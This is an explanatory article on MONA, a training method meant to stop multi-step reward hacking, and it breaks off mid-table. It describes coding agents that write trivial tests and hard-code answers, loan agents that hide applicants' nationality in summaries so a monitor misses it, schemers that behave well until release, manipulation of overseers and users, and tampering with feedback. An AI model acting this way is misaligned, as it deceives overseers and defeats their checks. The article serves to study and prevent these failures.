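An agent looking one step ahead compares 1 with −1 and goes up, while an agent looking two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and goes down. The more short-sighted agent is just lucky. Similarly, an agent with a short horizon can end up carrying out a multi-step hack if the preparatory steps happen to score well.

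Farquhar and colleagues reply that accidents are much less dangerous than a search for hacks. Long plans that look good but turn out badly are hard to find in the real world, and the researchers think a myopic agent is highly unlikely to find and exploit one without explicit planning.

This reply is more convincing for long hacks than for two-step hacks like the triangle trick. Suppose the overseer happens to prefer the hack's version of each preparatory step half the time, and these preferences are independent. A hack with four preparatory steps would then get through in one case out of 16, and a hack with one preparatory step in one case out of two. Only the preparatory steps depend on this chance, because the last step earns its reward immediately. The reply is also weaker if one bias, such as a taste for simplicity, affects the ratings of every step.

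MONA doesn't use later reward to reinforce the steps that prepare for a hack. An accidental hack therefore doesn't become more common when it succeeds, whereas under ordinary RL it would, and it doesn't become less common when the outcome is bad. It continues for as long as the overseer keeps approving the preparation.

### Goals that the training did not reward

The theorem describes what training rewards, but an agent may pursue a different goal. In *goal misgeneralization*, for example, an agent learns a goal that fits its training but differs from what its designers intended.

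Farquhar and colleagues describe how such a goal could defeat MONA. An agent might reason about its own goals and how it works, then choose a single action that commits its future selves to a plan. Training gives it no incentive to do this, but training might select, for other reasons, the kind of agent that thinks this is a good idea. They consider this a reasonable concern, though not a certainty, and trace it largely to Richard Ngo's 2020 essay *Arguments Against Myopic Training*.

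The essay's central point is that short-sighted training can still produce an agent that thinks far ahead. If the approval correctly reflects an action's long-term value, the agent can score well by working out the long-term consequences for itself. The theorem about ideal approval shows that with perfect approval, MONA and ordinary RL lead to equally good policies. The same careful planning would help an agent find either one. Better approval therefore makes the agent more useful and gives it more reason to think far ahead.

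Ngo also argues that a plan can manipulate an overseer before the agent carries it out. For example, an agent might write a novel one paragraph at a time, with an overseer who judges the first paragraph by predicting the rest. If the agent plans to fill the book with propaganda for AI, an overseer who predicts the text in detail may be swayed by the propaganda in the prediction. Predicting in less detail would avoid this, but according to Ngo, the overseer would then be unable to judge plans that depend on detail, such as the design of a rocket.

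This dilemma seems too strict for many tasks. A programmer can see that thorough tests will help without predicting any of the code. An overseer can also imagine finishing the novel without the agent, so that the prediction doesn't include the agent's propaganda. The objection is stronger for tasks like the rocket, although a cautious overseer would then mainly lose performance rather than safety. Ngo's broader point about thinking still holds, because no choice of overseer can ensure that the agent cares only about the current step.

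*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, explains why behavior in training cannot settle which motivations an AI has. It treats training as a process that strengthens whatever motivations lead to high-scoring behavior, and describes three kinds that could all score as well as possible in a simple model of training. *Fitness-seekers* pursue reward, or something else closely tied to the AI keeping its influence. *Schemers* want some later result and behave well in training so that they can pursue it after release. *Kludges* are collections of narrower drives and habits that together produce high scores.

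In the triangle task, one agent could write thorough tests because it wants the overseer's approval, another because it wants to be released unchanged, and a third out of habit. MONA gives all three the same score. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, warns that agents that behave almost identically in training can produce radically different results after release, depending on their motivations.

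Judging from how it scores actions, MONA would still penalize some schemes. Suppose a schemer gives up 0.1 in approval at the first step to prepare something that adds 0.4 in reward at the second. Ordinary RL reinforces this choice because the return, which excludes approval, rises by 0.4, whereas MONA discourages it because the first step's score falls by 0.1. But MONA does not penalize a schemer that takes only approved actions until training ends, and it has no effect on that schemer's plans.

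Long-term goals can also come from earlier stages of training. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, what current language models learn in pretraining substantially influences their behavior even after reinforcement learning. Its example is Claude 3 Opus, which rarely schemes but does so in certain contexts for values related to animal welfare. Farquhar and colleagues similarly suggest that if a developer gives a model a lasting character, the model may pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

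The follow-up post adds that the selection model omits how reflection and deliberation change an AI's motivations. This omission matters for MONA because the agent that commits its future selves to a plan decides to do so by reflecting on its own situation. None of the MONA experiments gave an agent a long-term goal and checked whether the training weakened that goal. Such an experiment would show more about this risk than another test of whether MONA prevents hacks that only the reward encourages.

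MONA may help indirectly by making an agent's written work easier to monitor. In the loan task, ordinary RL taught agents to hide information about applicants' nationality in their summaries, and MONA did not. A scheming agent could still hide its reasoning, but MONA would not have rewarded it for coordinating hidden messages across steps.

### Selection outside the training update

A developer can follow MONA exactly and still let the final return influence the early steps, simply by choosing which trained agent to keep.

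Suppose the overseer in the original two-step task gives both kinds of tests the same approval, so how often each agent writes trivial tests depends on chance. The developer trains ten agents and keeps the one with the highest average return. Trivial tests lead to a return of 1.9 and thorough tests to 1.5, so an agent that writes trivial tests with probability p averages 1.5 + 0.4p. An agent that writes them 70% of the time averages 1.78, and one that writes them 20% of the time averages 1.58. Of these two, the developer would keep the first, which has the worse habit, even though no training update rewarded writing trivial tests.

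Choosing one of ten agents once applies weak pressure and can only pick a habit that one of them already has. Repeated selection is more dangerous. In *population-based training*, a program keeps the agents with the best results, makes slightly altered copies of them and trains again. If the program measures results by the return, it could gradually find the same multi-step hacks as ordinary RL. Choosing prompts, learning rates or overseer instructions by the final return creates similar pressure.

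Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found a related effect in other learning systems. They studied algorithms that shift the distribution of their own inputs, as when a recommender changes its users' preferences or drives some users away. Adding meta-learning, an outer process that adjusts how a system learns, could reveal a hidden incentive to cause such shifts. In their toy model of content recommendation, strong meta-learners improved their performance by causing them.

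The triangle trick has the same structure, because the tests the agent writes become the input to its own next step. Krueger and colleagues also built small diagnostic tests for these incentives. Systems with meta-learning sometimes failed them, as did Q-learning, a standard method that learns the long-term value of each action. Both passed with a mitigation the researchers introduced. The researchers did not test MONA, but their results suggest that a developer should examine the whole selection process as well as the training update.

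Selecting agents by their total MONA score would not solve the problem. Each score is myopic, but when the scores are added up, the agent again gets credit for making its own later work easier. With the original approvals, an episode with trivial tests scores 1.1 for the tests and 1.0 for the code, a total of 2.1. An episode with thorough tests scores 1.3 for the tests and 0.6 for the code, a total of 1.9.

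A safer comparison would score each step separately, with every agent starting from the same states. The developer could have all ten agents write tests for the same problems, then give them the same sets of tests, written by someone else, and compare their code. An agent that had written easy tests would then get no advantage from them at the code step. The MONA paper reports a looser precaution for its language-model experiments, where the team needed settings that worked for both methods but did not tune them to maximize any particular quantity.

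The developer could also select agents by a ground-truth score, such as hidden tests for the triangle function, so that selection disfavors the hack. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes this kind of check as a way to create a dilemma for misaligned motivations, because behavior that earns reward in training may count against the agent in the developer's evaluation. The protection depends on the evaluation measuring what the developer wants, and it may weaken with repeated use because each round favors agents that happen to do well on those particular tests.

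## Experiments with language models under identical rewards

In the Camera Dropbox grid world, the approval came from a policy that already solved the task in the intended way. The MONA agent therefore had better information than the observed reward alone could give it, which could explain part of its good behavior. Farquhar and colleagues ruled out this explanation in two tasks with language models, test-driven development and loan applications. In both, agents trained with ordinary RL and agents trained with MONA received exactly the same reward for each step. The only difference was whether the reward for the second step, r₂, also counted toward the first:

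| Training | Score for step 1 | Score for step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | r₁ + γ · r₂ | r₂ |
| MONA | r₁ | r₂ |

The team regarded r₁ as a form of approval, because the tests and the loan summary matter only for what they contribute to the code and the loan decision. It did not add a separate approval.

A multi-step hack requires at least two steps. The agent in both tasks was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, and the team designed the tasks to make hacks easy to learn and measure. The experiments therefore test whether MONA's mechanism works in a language model, but they provide little evidence about how current agents would behave in long tasks.

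### Data and rewards in the coding task

The triangle problem is one of 1,149 in the data for test-driven development. Farquhar and colleagues started from a public collection called Mostly Basic Python Problems, but found many incorrect tests in it and some descriptions that even expert programmers could not interpret. So they had a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, rewrite the problems and produce new tests and solutions.

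To remove ambiguous problems, the team generated 20 solutions to each problem and grouped the solutions that passed and failed the same tests. They kept a problem only if the largest group had at least 10 more solutions than the second largest. Gemini then wrote more problems, which went through the same filter. The team used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Each has 10 to 20 ground-truth tests that the agent never sees.

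In the first step, the agent writes ten tests, and a frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash rates each one. A test earns 1 point if its input is valid and its expected output is correct, 0.3 if only one of these is true, and 0 if neither is. The reward is mostly the average of these scores, plus small terms for writing the right number of tests in the right format. This reward has a weight of 0.1 relative to the reward for the code.

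The rater does not score coverage, so ten copies of one correct test get full marks. Farquhar and colleagues deliberately left out coverage to represent an overseer who can check only part of the agent's work and depends on the agent for the rest.

At the second step, the agent sees the problem and its own tests, and writes the code. The reward is the fraction of those tests that the code passes, minus 0.002 for every character of code. For typical answers, this penalty is between 0.2 and 1.0, so it can be as large as the reward for passing all the tests.

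Ordinary RL therefore gives the agent two incentives to write easy tests, since the code passes more of them and can be shorter. It also gives the agent little incentive to earn a high rating. If the average rating fell from 1 to 0.5, the weighted reward would fall by only 0.05, which the agent could recover by shortening the code by 25 characters. Under MONA, shorter code does not raise the score for the tests, so the agent cannot make up for a lower rating this way.

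### The "bad programmer" prompt

Gemini 1.5 Flash had already trained so much on similar problems that further training would hardly have improved its code. Farquhar and colleagues therefore told it in the prompt that it was a "bad programmer" and should write an incorrect solution. This lowered its starting performance and left room for training to improve it.

Without the prompt, ordinary RL agents still learned the multi-step hack and MONA agents still did not. However, the MONA agents also learned nothing new, so the prompt was needed to show that MONA can teach a skill.

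The prompt makes the task less natural, though. Farquhar and colleagues believe that it subtly affects exploration and learning, because earlier training had less influence on how the model behaves when told to fail. The rater did not get this instruction, so it was effectively a better programmer than the agent at the start. MONA may work less well when the overseer is weaker than the agent, although checking a test is usually easier than writing a correct program.

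### What the coding agents learned

Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with each method, using a different random seed for each run. Before training, the tests were usually correct but somewhat narrow, and the code often had obvious mistakes. For example, when the model was asked for a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, it wrote one that returned the larger.

After 300 to 400 updates, both kinds of agents wrote better code, but their tests had begun to differ. One problem asked for a function that capitalizes the first and last letter of every word in a text. The ordinary RL agent tested it only on single words and an empty text. The MONA agent also tried whole sentences, single letters and a text made up of spaces. The ordinary RL agent's narrower tests were an early sign of reward hacking that the training curves did not yet clearly show.

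After about 500 updates, the ordinary RL agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and the agent's function simply returned its input. The MONA agent called Python's built-in sorting function. This correct answer is only eight characters longer, which lowers the reward by 0.016. Later in training, the ordinary RL agent settled on an even simpler strategy of repeating one test and writing code that always returned the same value.

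The ordinary RL agents finished with higher observed reward, but the MONA agents scored higher on the ground-truth tests. The first result is almost true by definition, because only ordinary RL optimizes total reward. The second is more important, because a developer who compared the agents by observed reward would have chosen the ones that were worse at programming.

The MONA agents avoided the hack that ordinary RL agents learned from the same reward. They also learned to program better, as their ground-truth score rose during training.

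### Why the MONA agents kept writing good tests

In the invented two-step example, the overseer valued coverage and gave thorough tests higher approval, but the rater in the real experiment had no such preference. Because r₁ did not reward the MONA agents for testing both a word and a sentence, their varied tests probably came mostly from tendencies the model already had. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that removing later rewards removes the pressure toward trivial tests, but much weaker evidence that approval can teach an agent to plan ahead.

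The rater may even have slightly favored simple tests, because they are easier to get right. In the capitalization problem, one of the MONA agent's tests used a five-word sentence and gave the wrong expected output. Under the rating rules, such a test earns 0.3, while a correct test of a single letter earns 1. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly warns that rewarding a test whenever all correct programs pass it encourages trivial or overly permissive tests. It proposes rewarding tests for telling correct programs from incorrect ones.

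With longer training, a MONA agent might therefore drift toward easy tests just to increase r₁. MONA would not prevent this, because it would be a single-step hack. The drift did not appear in the ten runs, and an overseer who gave some credit for coverage would make it less likely.

Some agents used the single-step hack of listing the expected answers in a long chain of if-else statements. The length penalty helped here because ten special cases take many more characters than a short general solution. If each case took 40 characters, the chain would lose 0.8 in reward. MONA's good result therefore depended partly on an ordinary fix for a hack that MONA does not address.

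Trivial tests are also a known problem outside research on MONA. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes "self-collusion", in which a single model writes both code and tests and makes the tests trivial to earn easy rewards. The paper presents this as the motivation for its method and does not measure how often it happens. According to the paper, single-model systems have to hide the code from the test writer to prevent collusion, which makes the tests worse at finding specific bugs.

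The MONA experiment suggests that hiding the code from an agent while it writes tests does not always prevent it from writing trivial ones. The agent wrote its tests before any code existed, but ordinary RL still trained it to make them trivial, because the reward for the code also reinforced the earlier step of writing the tests.

*Code-A1* uses two models with opposing rewards instead. One gets more reward when its code passes the tests, and the other gets more when its valid tests make the code fail. This removes the shared incentive for easy tests, but the method needs a correct solution to every training problem to check the tests against. MONA is intended for tasks where nobody has such a solution.

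### Loan applications

Anyone who reads the tests can see the coding hack. The hack is much harder to see in the loan task, where the agent must summarize a fictional application without mentioning nationality and then decide from that summary.

A program generated the applications with random ages, incomes, genders, educations and occupations. It set each applicant's expenses slightly above or below their income. It labeled an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed a random 30% of the labels. Finally, it made every applicant labeled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labeled "reject" English. Nationality therefore predicts the label in 100% of cases, and cash flow predicts it in 70%.

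A decision that matches the label earns 1, and any other decision earns −1. An agent that relies on cash flow can therefore expect

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

which is the best possible reward without nationality. An agent that uses nationality can reach 1.0. The designers wanted an agent that stops at 0.4, because it treats the applicants more fairly.

The reward for the summary comes from a monitor, another frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash. It rates the summary from 0 (no reference to nationality) to 10 (nationality used as guidance for the decision). A summary that only implies a nationality gets a 5. The program multiplies the rating by −0.1, so the worst summary loses a full point. The monitor reads everything the agent writes, and the agent has no private scratchpad for planning.

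Farquhar and colleagues trained five agents with each method. Both kinds almost completely avoided the monitor's penalty, which stayed below 0.002 on average. The MONA agents' decisions earned a reward of about 0.4, while the ordinary RL agents' decisions came close to a perfect score, which should be impossible without knowing the applicant's nationality. The RL agents' summaries had come to encode nationality in a form that the monitor did not catch.

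### The swap test

A suspiciously high score suggests that an agent is using nationality but does not prove it. To test this directly, the team changed the nationality in each application and left everything else the same, including the correct label. An agent that decides only by cash flow should still earn 0.4 after the swap. An agent that decides only by nationality should now get every decision wrong, so its reward should fall from 1 to −1.

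The ordinary RL agents' reward fell sharply, while the MONA agents' reward barely changed. Nationality therefore influenced the ordinary RL agents' decisions. The test works even if nobody can find the signal in the text, but only if the developer already suspects nationality. For an unknown hack, the developer would have no obvious detail to swap.

As in the coding task, the approval did little to guide the MONA agents. The monitor's penalty was so close to zero that r₁ hardly varied, which left little for training to reinforce. A summary that left out the applicant's income would have received the same r₁ as a useful one. The agents' summaries remained useful because the untrained model already wrote useful ones, and the agents mainly had to learn to make better decisions from them. This reward would not have taught the model to prepare for the next step in a task where it did not already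 know how.

### Whether the hack needed both steps

The team used the comparison with a frozen Gemini model, described earlier, to check whether the hack needed both steps. They measured the share of its reward that the agent gained by deciding for itself, which they call the *learned decision advantage*. It was about 50% for the MONA agents throughout training. For the ordinary RL agents, it started low and rose to about the same level as they learned to coordinate the two steps.

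A learned decision advantage of 50% means different things for the two methods. If a MONA agent earns 0.4, the frozen model earns 0.2 from the same summaries, which corresponds to 60% correct decisions. The agent does better because it has learned to focus on cash flow. If an ordinary RL agent earns nearly 1.0, the frozen model earns about 0.5, or 75% correct decisions. That is more than cash flow alone allows, so the late summaries probably still swayed the frozen model toward relying on the applicant's nationality.

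These are rough calculations from approximate figures, but they suggest that the final hack depended only partly on coordination. A high learned decision advantage doesn't prove that an agent is hacking, since the MONA agents had one too. The evidence for a multi-step hack is the rise during ordinary RL training, together with the swap test.

### Hidden information without pressure from a monitor

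The monitor's penalty for mentioning nationality probably did not cause the hidden signal, although an agent that is punished for mentioning nationality and rewarded for using it has a reason to hide what it is doing. In one experiment, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score and so rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The results hardly changed. The ordinary RL agent still did not mention nationality in its summaries, and still encoded it.

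Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention nationality before their training began, and they suspect ordinary safety training was the reason. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the agent tries. With the sign reversed, openly mentioning nationality could have earned as much reward as a correct decision, but the agent almost never tried this, so it did not discover the reward.

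In the run with the mistake, a myopic agent still had a strong incentive to mention nationality, because the reward came at the same step. If it did not mention nationality, the reason was its starting habits rather than MONA. The team saw a similar effect in early versions of the coding task, where the model had so little tendency to hack that both methods produced safe agents. Starting habits can therefore hide a difference between the methods, or make either look safer than it is.

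*Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study from 2025, found similar behavior in another model. The researchers built a loan data set from the MONA paper's description and trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, with GRPO. The correct answer was to accept every Canadian and reject every American. The model wrote its reasoning and recommendation in one response, and no monitor scored the reasoning.

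The model learned the bias within about 150 updates. On 2,000 new applications, its recommendations matched the applicant's nationality about 99.5% of the time. It mentioned nationality in 43.9% of its responses, close to the 42.8% before training, but never gave it as a reason for a decision.

The researchers then took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality, and changed the nationality in the application while keeping the reasoning the same. About 85% of the recommendations did not change, which suggests that most of nationality's influence passed through the reasoning. One reader objected that the model may have decided before it wrote any reasoning, and then used the text as a record of its decision. When the researchers let the model add to the fixed reasoning, the share of unchanged recommendations dropped to 75%, so the fixed text did not fully determine the answer.

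This supports the lesson of the reversed monitor, because an agent can hide the basis of its decisions even when nothing in training punishes honesty. It also shows a limit of MONA, which would have trained this model the same way as ordinary RL because the reasoning and the recommendation belong to a single step with a single reward. MONA could help only if the developer split the response into two steps, scored the reasoning separately, and did not use the recommendation's reward to train the reasoning.

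### The inconclusive auction task

Farquhar and colleagues built a third language-model task, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. In each auction, an agent has a limit, which is the most the item is worth to it. The winner's reward is its limit minus the price it pays. Each agent has the higher limit in exactly half of the auctions in an episode. In some versions, the agents can send each other messages.

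Suppose one agent has limits of 10 and 6 in two auctions, and the other has limits of 6 and 10. If they compete, each wins one auction at a price of about 6 and earns about 4. If they agree to take turns, each can win its better auction for a penny and earn 9.99. The team expected ordinary RL to teach the agents to collude this way. MONA treated each auction as a separate unit, however many rounds of bidding it took, so the team expected MONA agents to start low and bid up to their limits.

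The MONA agents did what the team expected, but so did the ordinary RL agents. During training, the ordinary RL agents tried several ways to share their limits, including open statements, hints and patterns in their opening bids. Their rewards rose sharply when they cooperated, but they always went back to competing.

Farquhar and colleagues think the training setup was the most likely cause, because the episodes were much longer and both agents were learning at once. Since ordinary RL did not learn a lasting hack, the task could not test whether MONA prevents one. The result does show that ordinary RL may not turn a multi-step hack into a stable behavior, even when the hack is profitable and an agent tries it repeatedly. The two successful tasks therefore don't indicate how often such hacks would arise in training not designed to produce them.

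### Replications and longer tests

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of either language-model experiment or a test of MONA on a language-model task with more than two steps. Heath reproduced and extended only Camera Dropbox, the easiest of the three published environments to reproduce because the DeepMind team had released its code. *Do models say what they learn?* used a similar loan data set but did not train any agent with MONA.

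Wei and colleagues' experiment with turn-decomposed PPO is probably the closest test on a longer task, but they did not measure whether this training method reduced multi-step reward hacking.

An outside team could repeat much of the original work, because Farquhar and colleagues published their prompts, reward rules, recipe for the loan data, and randomly selected transcripts from both tasks. They did not release the proprietary details of their reinforcement learning program, so an exact copy is impossible. A replication with another model and a public training program would be more informative than an exact copy, because it would show whether the results depend on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

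The original team said it first tried more realistic tasks, but even ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning was very hard to get working on language models at the time. This is much easier now that developers routinely train agents over many turns. The core team has since moved on to other projects and encouraged others to run these tests.

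## How the method differs from other ways of training

MONA and ordinary RL can use identical rewards, as they did in the language-model experiments, but other training methods may also differ from MONA in what their feedback measures. A commenter on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues asked whether MONA just means giving feedback on the process rather than the outcome. One of the researchers replied that it also means not passing rewards backward in time, a partly separate choice.

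The table therefore compares the methods on whether the feedback on a step uses what happened after it, and whether rewards for later steps also count toward earlier ones. The last column shows what these differences mean for the triangle task.

| Training method | Does a step's feedback use later results? | Do later rewards flow back? | Tests it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome RL | Yes | Yes | Tests that are easy to pass |
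| Process supervision with ordinary RL | Sometimes | Yes | Tests that look correct and are easy to pass |
| Human feedback on whole conversations | Yes | Yes | Tests that leave the user satisfied at the end |
| Plain myopic training | No | No | None in particular |
| Human feedback on single replies | Usually not | No | Tests the rater likes |
| Imitation | No | There are no rewards | Tests like an expert's |
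| Decoupled approval | No | No | Tests the overseer considers useful |
| MONA | No | No | Tests the overseer considers useful |

### Reinforcement learning on outcomes

Plain outcome RL rewards the finished work and trains every step on that reward. Its strength is that it can find plans nobody foresaw. Suppose the agent happens to begin its tests with the hardest cases, and this raises the reward for its code from 0.6 to 0.7. Outcome RL reinforces the habit even if no one on the team knows it helps. It also reinforces trivial tests, and more strongly, because they raise the reward to 1.0.

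A model trained with MONA learns neither habit unless the overseer happens to approve of it. In some fields this would be a serious loss. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of computer chips. A program can improve a chip's layout using measurements of its area and power consumption, while feedback on each design decision would require detailed expert knowledge. The paper generally recommends outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

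### Myopic training without approval

Like MONA, plain myopic training ignores later rewards, but it doesn't replace them with an overseer's approval. It fails when a useful early step brings no immediate reward. For example, suppose the agent can first ask the user what the function should do with three lengths that cannot form a triangle. The answer would improve both the tests and the code, but the question carries a penalty of 0.02 and receives no reward, so plain myopic training makes the agent stop asking. Under MONA, an overseer who understands why the question is useful can prevent this by giving it an approval of 0.2.

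Farquhar and colleagues note that a myopic agent is sometimes good enough without approval, and their experiments suggest two cases where this might be true. In the auction task, each auction had its own profit, so an agent could learn to bid sensibly from one auction at a time. Plain myopic training can also be enough if the model already prepares well for later steps and only has to improve at the steps that earn reward. Gemini's varied tests and useful loan summaries came mostly from such existing habits. But if those habits drift, plain myopic training has nothing to correct them.

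In 2016, Jiang and colleagues studied shortening an agent's horizon as a way to reduce overfitting, in which an agent does well in training but poorly in new situations. MONA shortens the horizon to reduce reward hacking, which is a separate problem because an agent that generalizes perfectly can still pursue a faulty reward.

### Process supervision

Process supervision gives feedback on each step of a solution. One reason to use it is that a model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, a model had to work out how many face masks someone uses every two days. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the right answer, 12.

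In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. They used the labels to train a *process reward model*, which predicts whether each step is correct. Out of many solutions to each test problem, the one this model rated highest had the correct final answer 78.2% of the time. On recent science and mathematics exams, the figure was 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final results.

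These labels measure something different from MONA's approval. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that they show whether a step is correct, which doesn't necessarily mean the model is on the right path. Uesato and colleagues asked for slightly more foresight by having annotators also mark a step as a major mistake if the model would have to undo it to reach the correct solution.

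Lightman and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, so no reward flowed back from later steps to earlier ones in training. But they ranked solutions by multiplying the probabilities that the individual steps were correct, which can have a similar effect. Suppose a reward model that ignores test coverage gives trivial tests and the code that follows them 0.99 each, for a score of 0.98, but gives thorough tests 0.95 and their code 0.80, for a score of 0.76. The solution with trivial tests then ranks higher, partly because those tests made the next step easier to get right.

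Farquhar and colleagues' main objection is that when developers use step scores in ordinary RL, the agent learns a process that both looks good and leads to a high final reward, as it did in their coding experiment. Giving feedback on the process therefore does not make training myopic.

This objection does not apply to one of the methods that Uesato and colleagues tested, which treated each reasoning step as its own episode. The model wrote 96 versions of the next step, continued from the one that a process reward model scored highest, and then learned to imitate the selected steps. This is close to MONA, although some information about outcomes still affected the trained model. The process reward model started from the weights of a model that predicted final results, and the team used final-answer errors to choose the best of five training rounds.

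The results on grade-school mathematics show how this training compared with imitation and with a method that picked whole solutions using a reward model trained on final results:

| Training | Wrong answers, one attempt | Wrong answers, 96 attempts and a reward model | Correct answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of written solutions | 41.1% | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then one-step episodes | 34.4% | 12.9% | 3.8% |
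| Imitation, then whole solutions | 31.2% | 12.7% | 3.4% |

With one attempt per problem, the model trained on one-step episodes had an error rate about three percentage points higher than the one trained on whole solutions. The gap nearly disappeared when a reward model helped choose among 96 attempts. The two methods also used different reward models, so the short horizon may not explain the whole difference. Uesato and colleagues expect process and outcome feedback to agree more in mathematics than elsewhere, because a wrong step rarely helps a model reach the right answer. In other tasks, an undesired step such as manipulating a user may raise the final score.

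Some current methods include outcomes in the step scores, which would break MONA's rule even if the program trained each step separately. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that developers do this for agents because it is often unclear whether an individual action is correct. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes adding the discounted correctness of the final answer to each step's score.

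*VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained on a process reward model's scores can exploit systematic errors in those scores. A MONA agent trained with learned approval can exploit errors in that approval in the same way.

### Human feedback on replies and conversations

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot on people's ratings or comparisons of its replies. Each reply is usually a complete episode. In the triangle task, a person could rate the tests as one reply and the code as another, and each rating would affect only its own reply. This would be MONA with human approval and no reward from the environment.

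The MONA team agrees that MONA and RLHF are similar. It sees its work as giving a safety reason to train on single replies instead of whole conversations. The team says MONA's advantage over RLHF is that it also allows some optimization of an environment reward. For example, the triangle agent can learn from whether its code passes the tests as well as from a rater's opinion of the code. MONA also explicitly rules out approval based on later results. The definition of RLHF has no such rule, although a typical chatbot rater sees only the conversation up to the reply.

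Multi-turn RLHF is different because it trains a series of replies on how the whole conversation turns out. Suppose the agent in the triangle function conversation reports that its code passed all ten tests, and the pleased user gives the finished conversation the highest rating. Training then rewards the agent for the trivial tests.

The agent may also learn to change what the user wants. Uesato and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that maximizes a user's total reported satisfaction by steering the user toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. In the triangle task, the agent might use its first reply to convince the user that ten simple tests are the professional standard, so that the user expects less later. Uesato and colleagues point out that rating each action separately removes this incentive. The MONA paper made largely the same argument more than two years later.

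### Imitation

An agent can also learn by copying an expert, which removes the incentive for reward hacking because there is no reward. An expert programmer would write thorough triangle tests and correct code, and the agent would learn to do the same. But the agent also copies the expert's mistakes, and an agent that imitates the expert perfectly cannot surpass the expert.

Farquhar and colleagues describe MONA with exact approval as one step of improvement over an expert, and imitation as zero steps. The mathematics results suggest that this advantage over imitation can appear in practice, since training on one-step episodes reduced errors in single attempts.

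Developers often add a penalty to reinforcement learning for moving too far from the model's initial behavior. This is a milder form of imitation, because a language model gets much of that behavior from imitating human text. Farquhar and colleagues object that this distance does not measure how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. For example, ten valid tests of triangles with equal sides look like ordinary code, so the penalty might hardly discourage them.

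### Letting the overseer choose the actions

If a model can judge an agent's steps, it could perhaps choose the steps itself. A commenter on the January 2025 blog post suggested comparing MONA with an overseer model that acts directly, sees the results and undoes its mistakes. The commenter expected a MONA agent to do one of the following:

- choose the same actions as the overseer
- propose actions that look impressive but are useless
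- find useful actions that the overseer would not have thought of

Training the agent is worthwhile only in the last case. If the agent learns to propose actions that look impressive but are useless, the overseer would do better without it.

One of the researchers replied that the results looked like the last case, because ground-truth scores rose in both language-model tasks during MONA training. The agent and the overseer started as the same model, so the agent's initial score shows roughly what the overseer could do alone.

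The reply also gives reasons for caution. In the coding task, the "bad programmer" prompt lowered the agent's initial score below what the overseer would have scored. The researcher expected the same result without the prompt from a strong model that had not yet had much coding training. In both tasks, the agent also learned from information that did not come from the overseer, such as whether the code passed the tests. The experiments therefore show that an agent can improve on its starting ability with both kinds of feedback, but not that it can do so from approval alone. They also did not include an overseer that could undo its mistakes.

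Approval alone could still be enough for tasks that are easier to judge than to do. MONA is much less useful if the overseer finds judging just as hard.

Another commenter proposed a compromise in which a weaker, trusted model makes the decisions and a stronger model advises it. The stronger model would be trained only on how highly the weaker one rated its advice. This arrangement is essentially MONA, unless developers also train the weaker model to succeed at the task. According to the replies, that training would teach the weaker model to accept whatever advice worked, so it would no longer limit what the stronger model could do.

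### Decoupled approval

MONA leaves the agent with an incentive to tamper with the approval of its current step. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to remove part of that incentive. At each step, the agent samples two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, and the overseer rates the other, called the *query*. Training then makes the query more or less likely depending on its rating.

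In an invented version of the triangle task, the agent can hide a command in its test file that adds 5 to the rating the program records at that step. The overseer gives honest tests 0.4 and the file with the hidden command 0.2. If the overseer rates the action that the agent carries out, the program records 5.2 for tampering and 0.4 for honest tests.

With decoupling, the extra 5 goes to whichever query the overseer is rating. If the agent carries out each action half the time, both queries get an average bonus of 2.5. The average rating is then 2.9 for honest tests and 2.7 for the tampered file, so training favors honest tests by 0.2, the same difference as without tampering.

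The general proof works the same way. Let δ be the overseer's true rating of the query k, and c the amount that tampering adds. In a policy-gradient method, the average update is

E[(δ + c) · ∇log π(k)] = E[δ · ∇log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k)]

Here ∇log π(k) is the change in the model's weights that makes k more likely. Its average over all the queries the policy might pick is zero, so the last term disappears. We can separate out E[c] only because the agent picks the query independently of the action it carries out.

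The proof also assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every query's rating, which is not true in many realistic cases. A misleading explanation, for example, raises only the rating of the step that contains it, so decoupling would not prevent an agent from flattering its overseer. The overseer also has to rate an action that the agent may not have carried out, so the overseer cannot rely on seeing the action's immediate result.

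Uesato, Kumar and colleagues tested the method in a three-dimensional simulation in which the agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the feedback, and the agent can change the feedback by moving the blocks. These are the results for ordinary RL and for the policy-gradient versions of the approval methods:

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
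| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary RL with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
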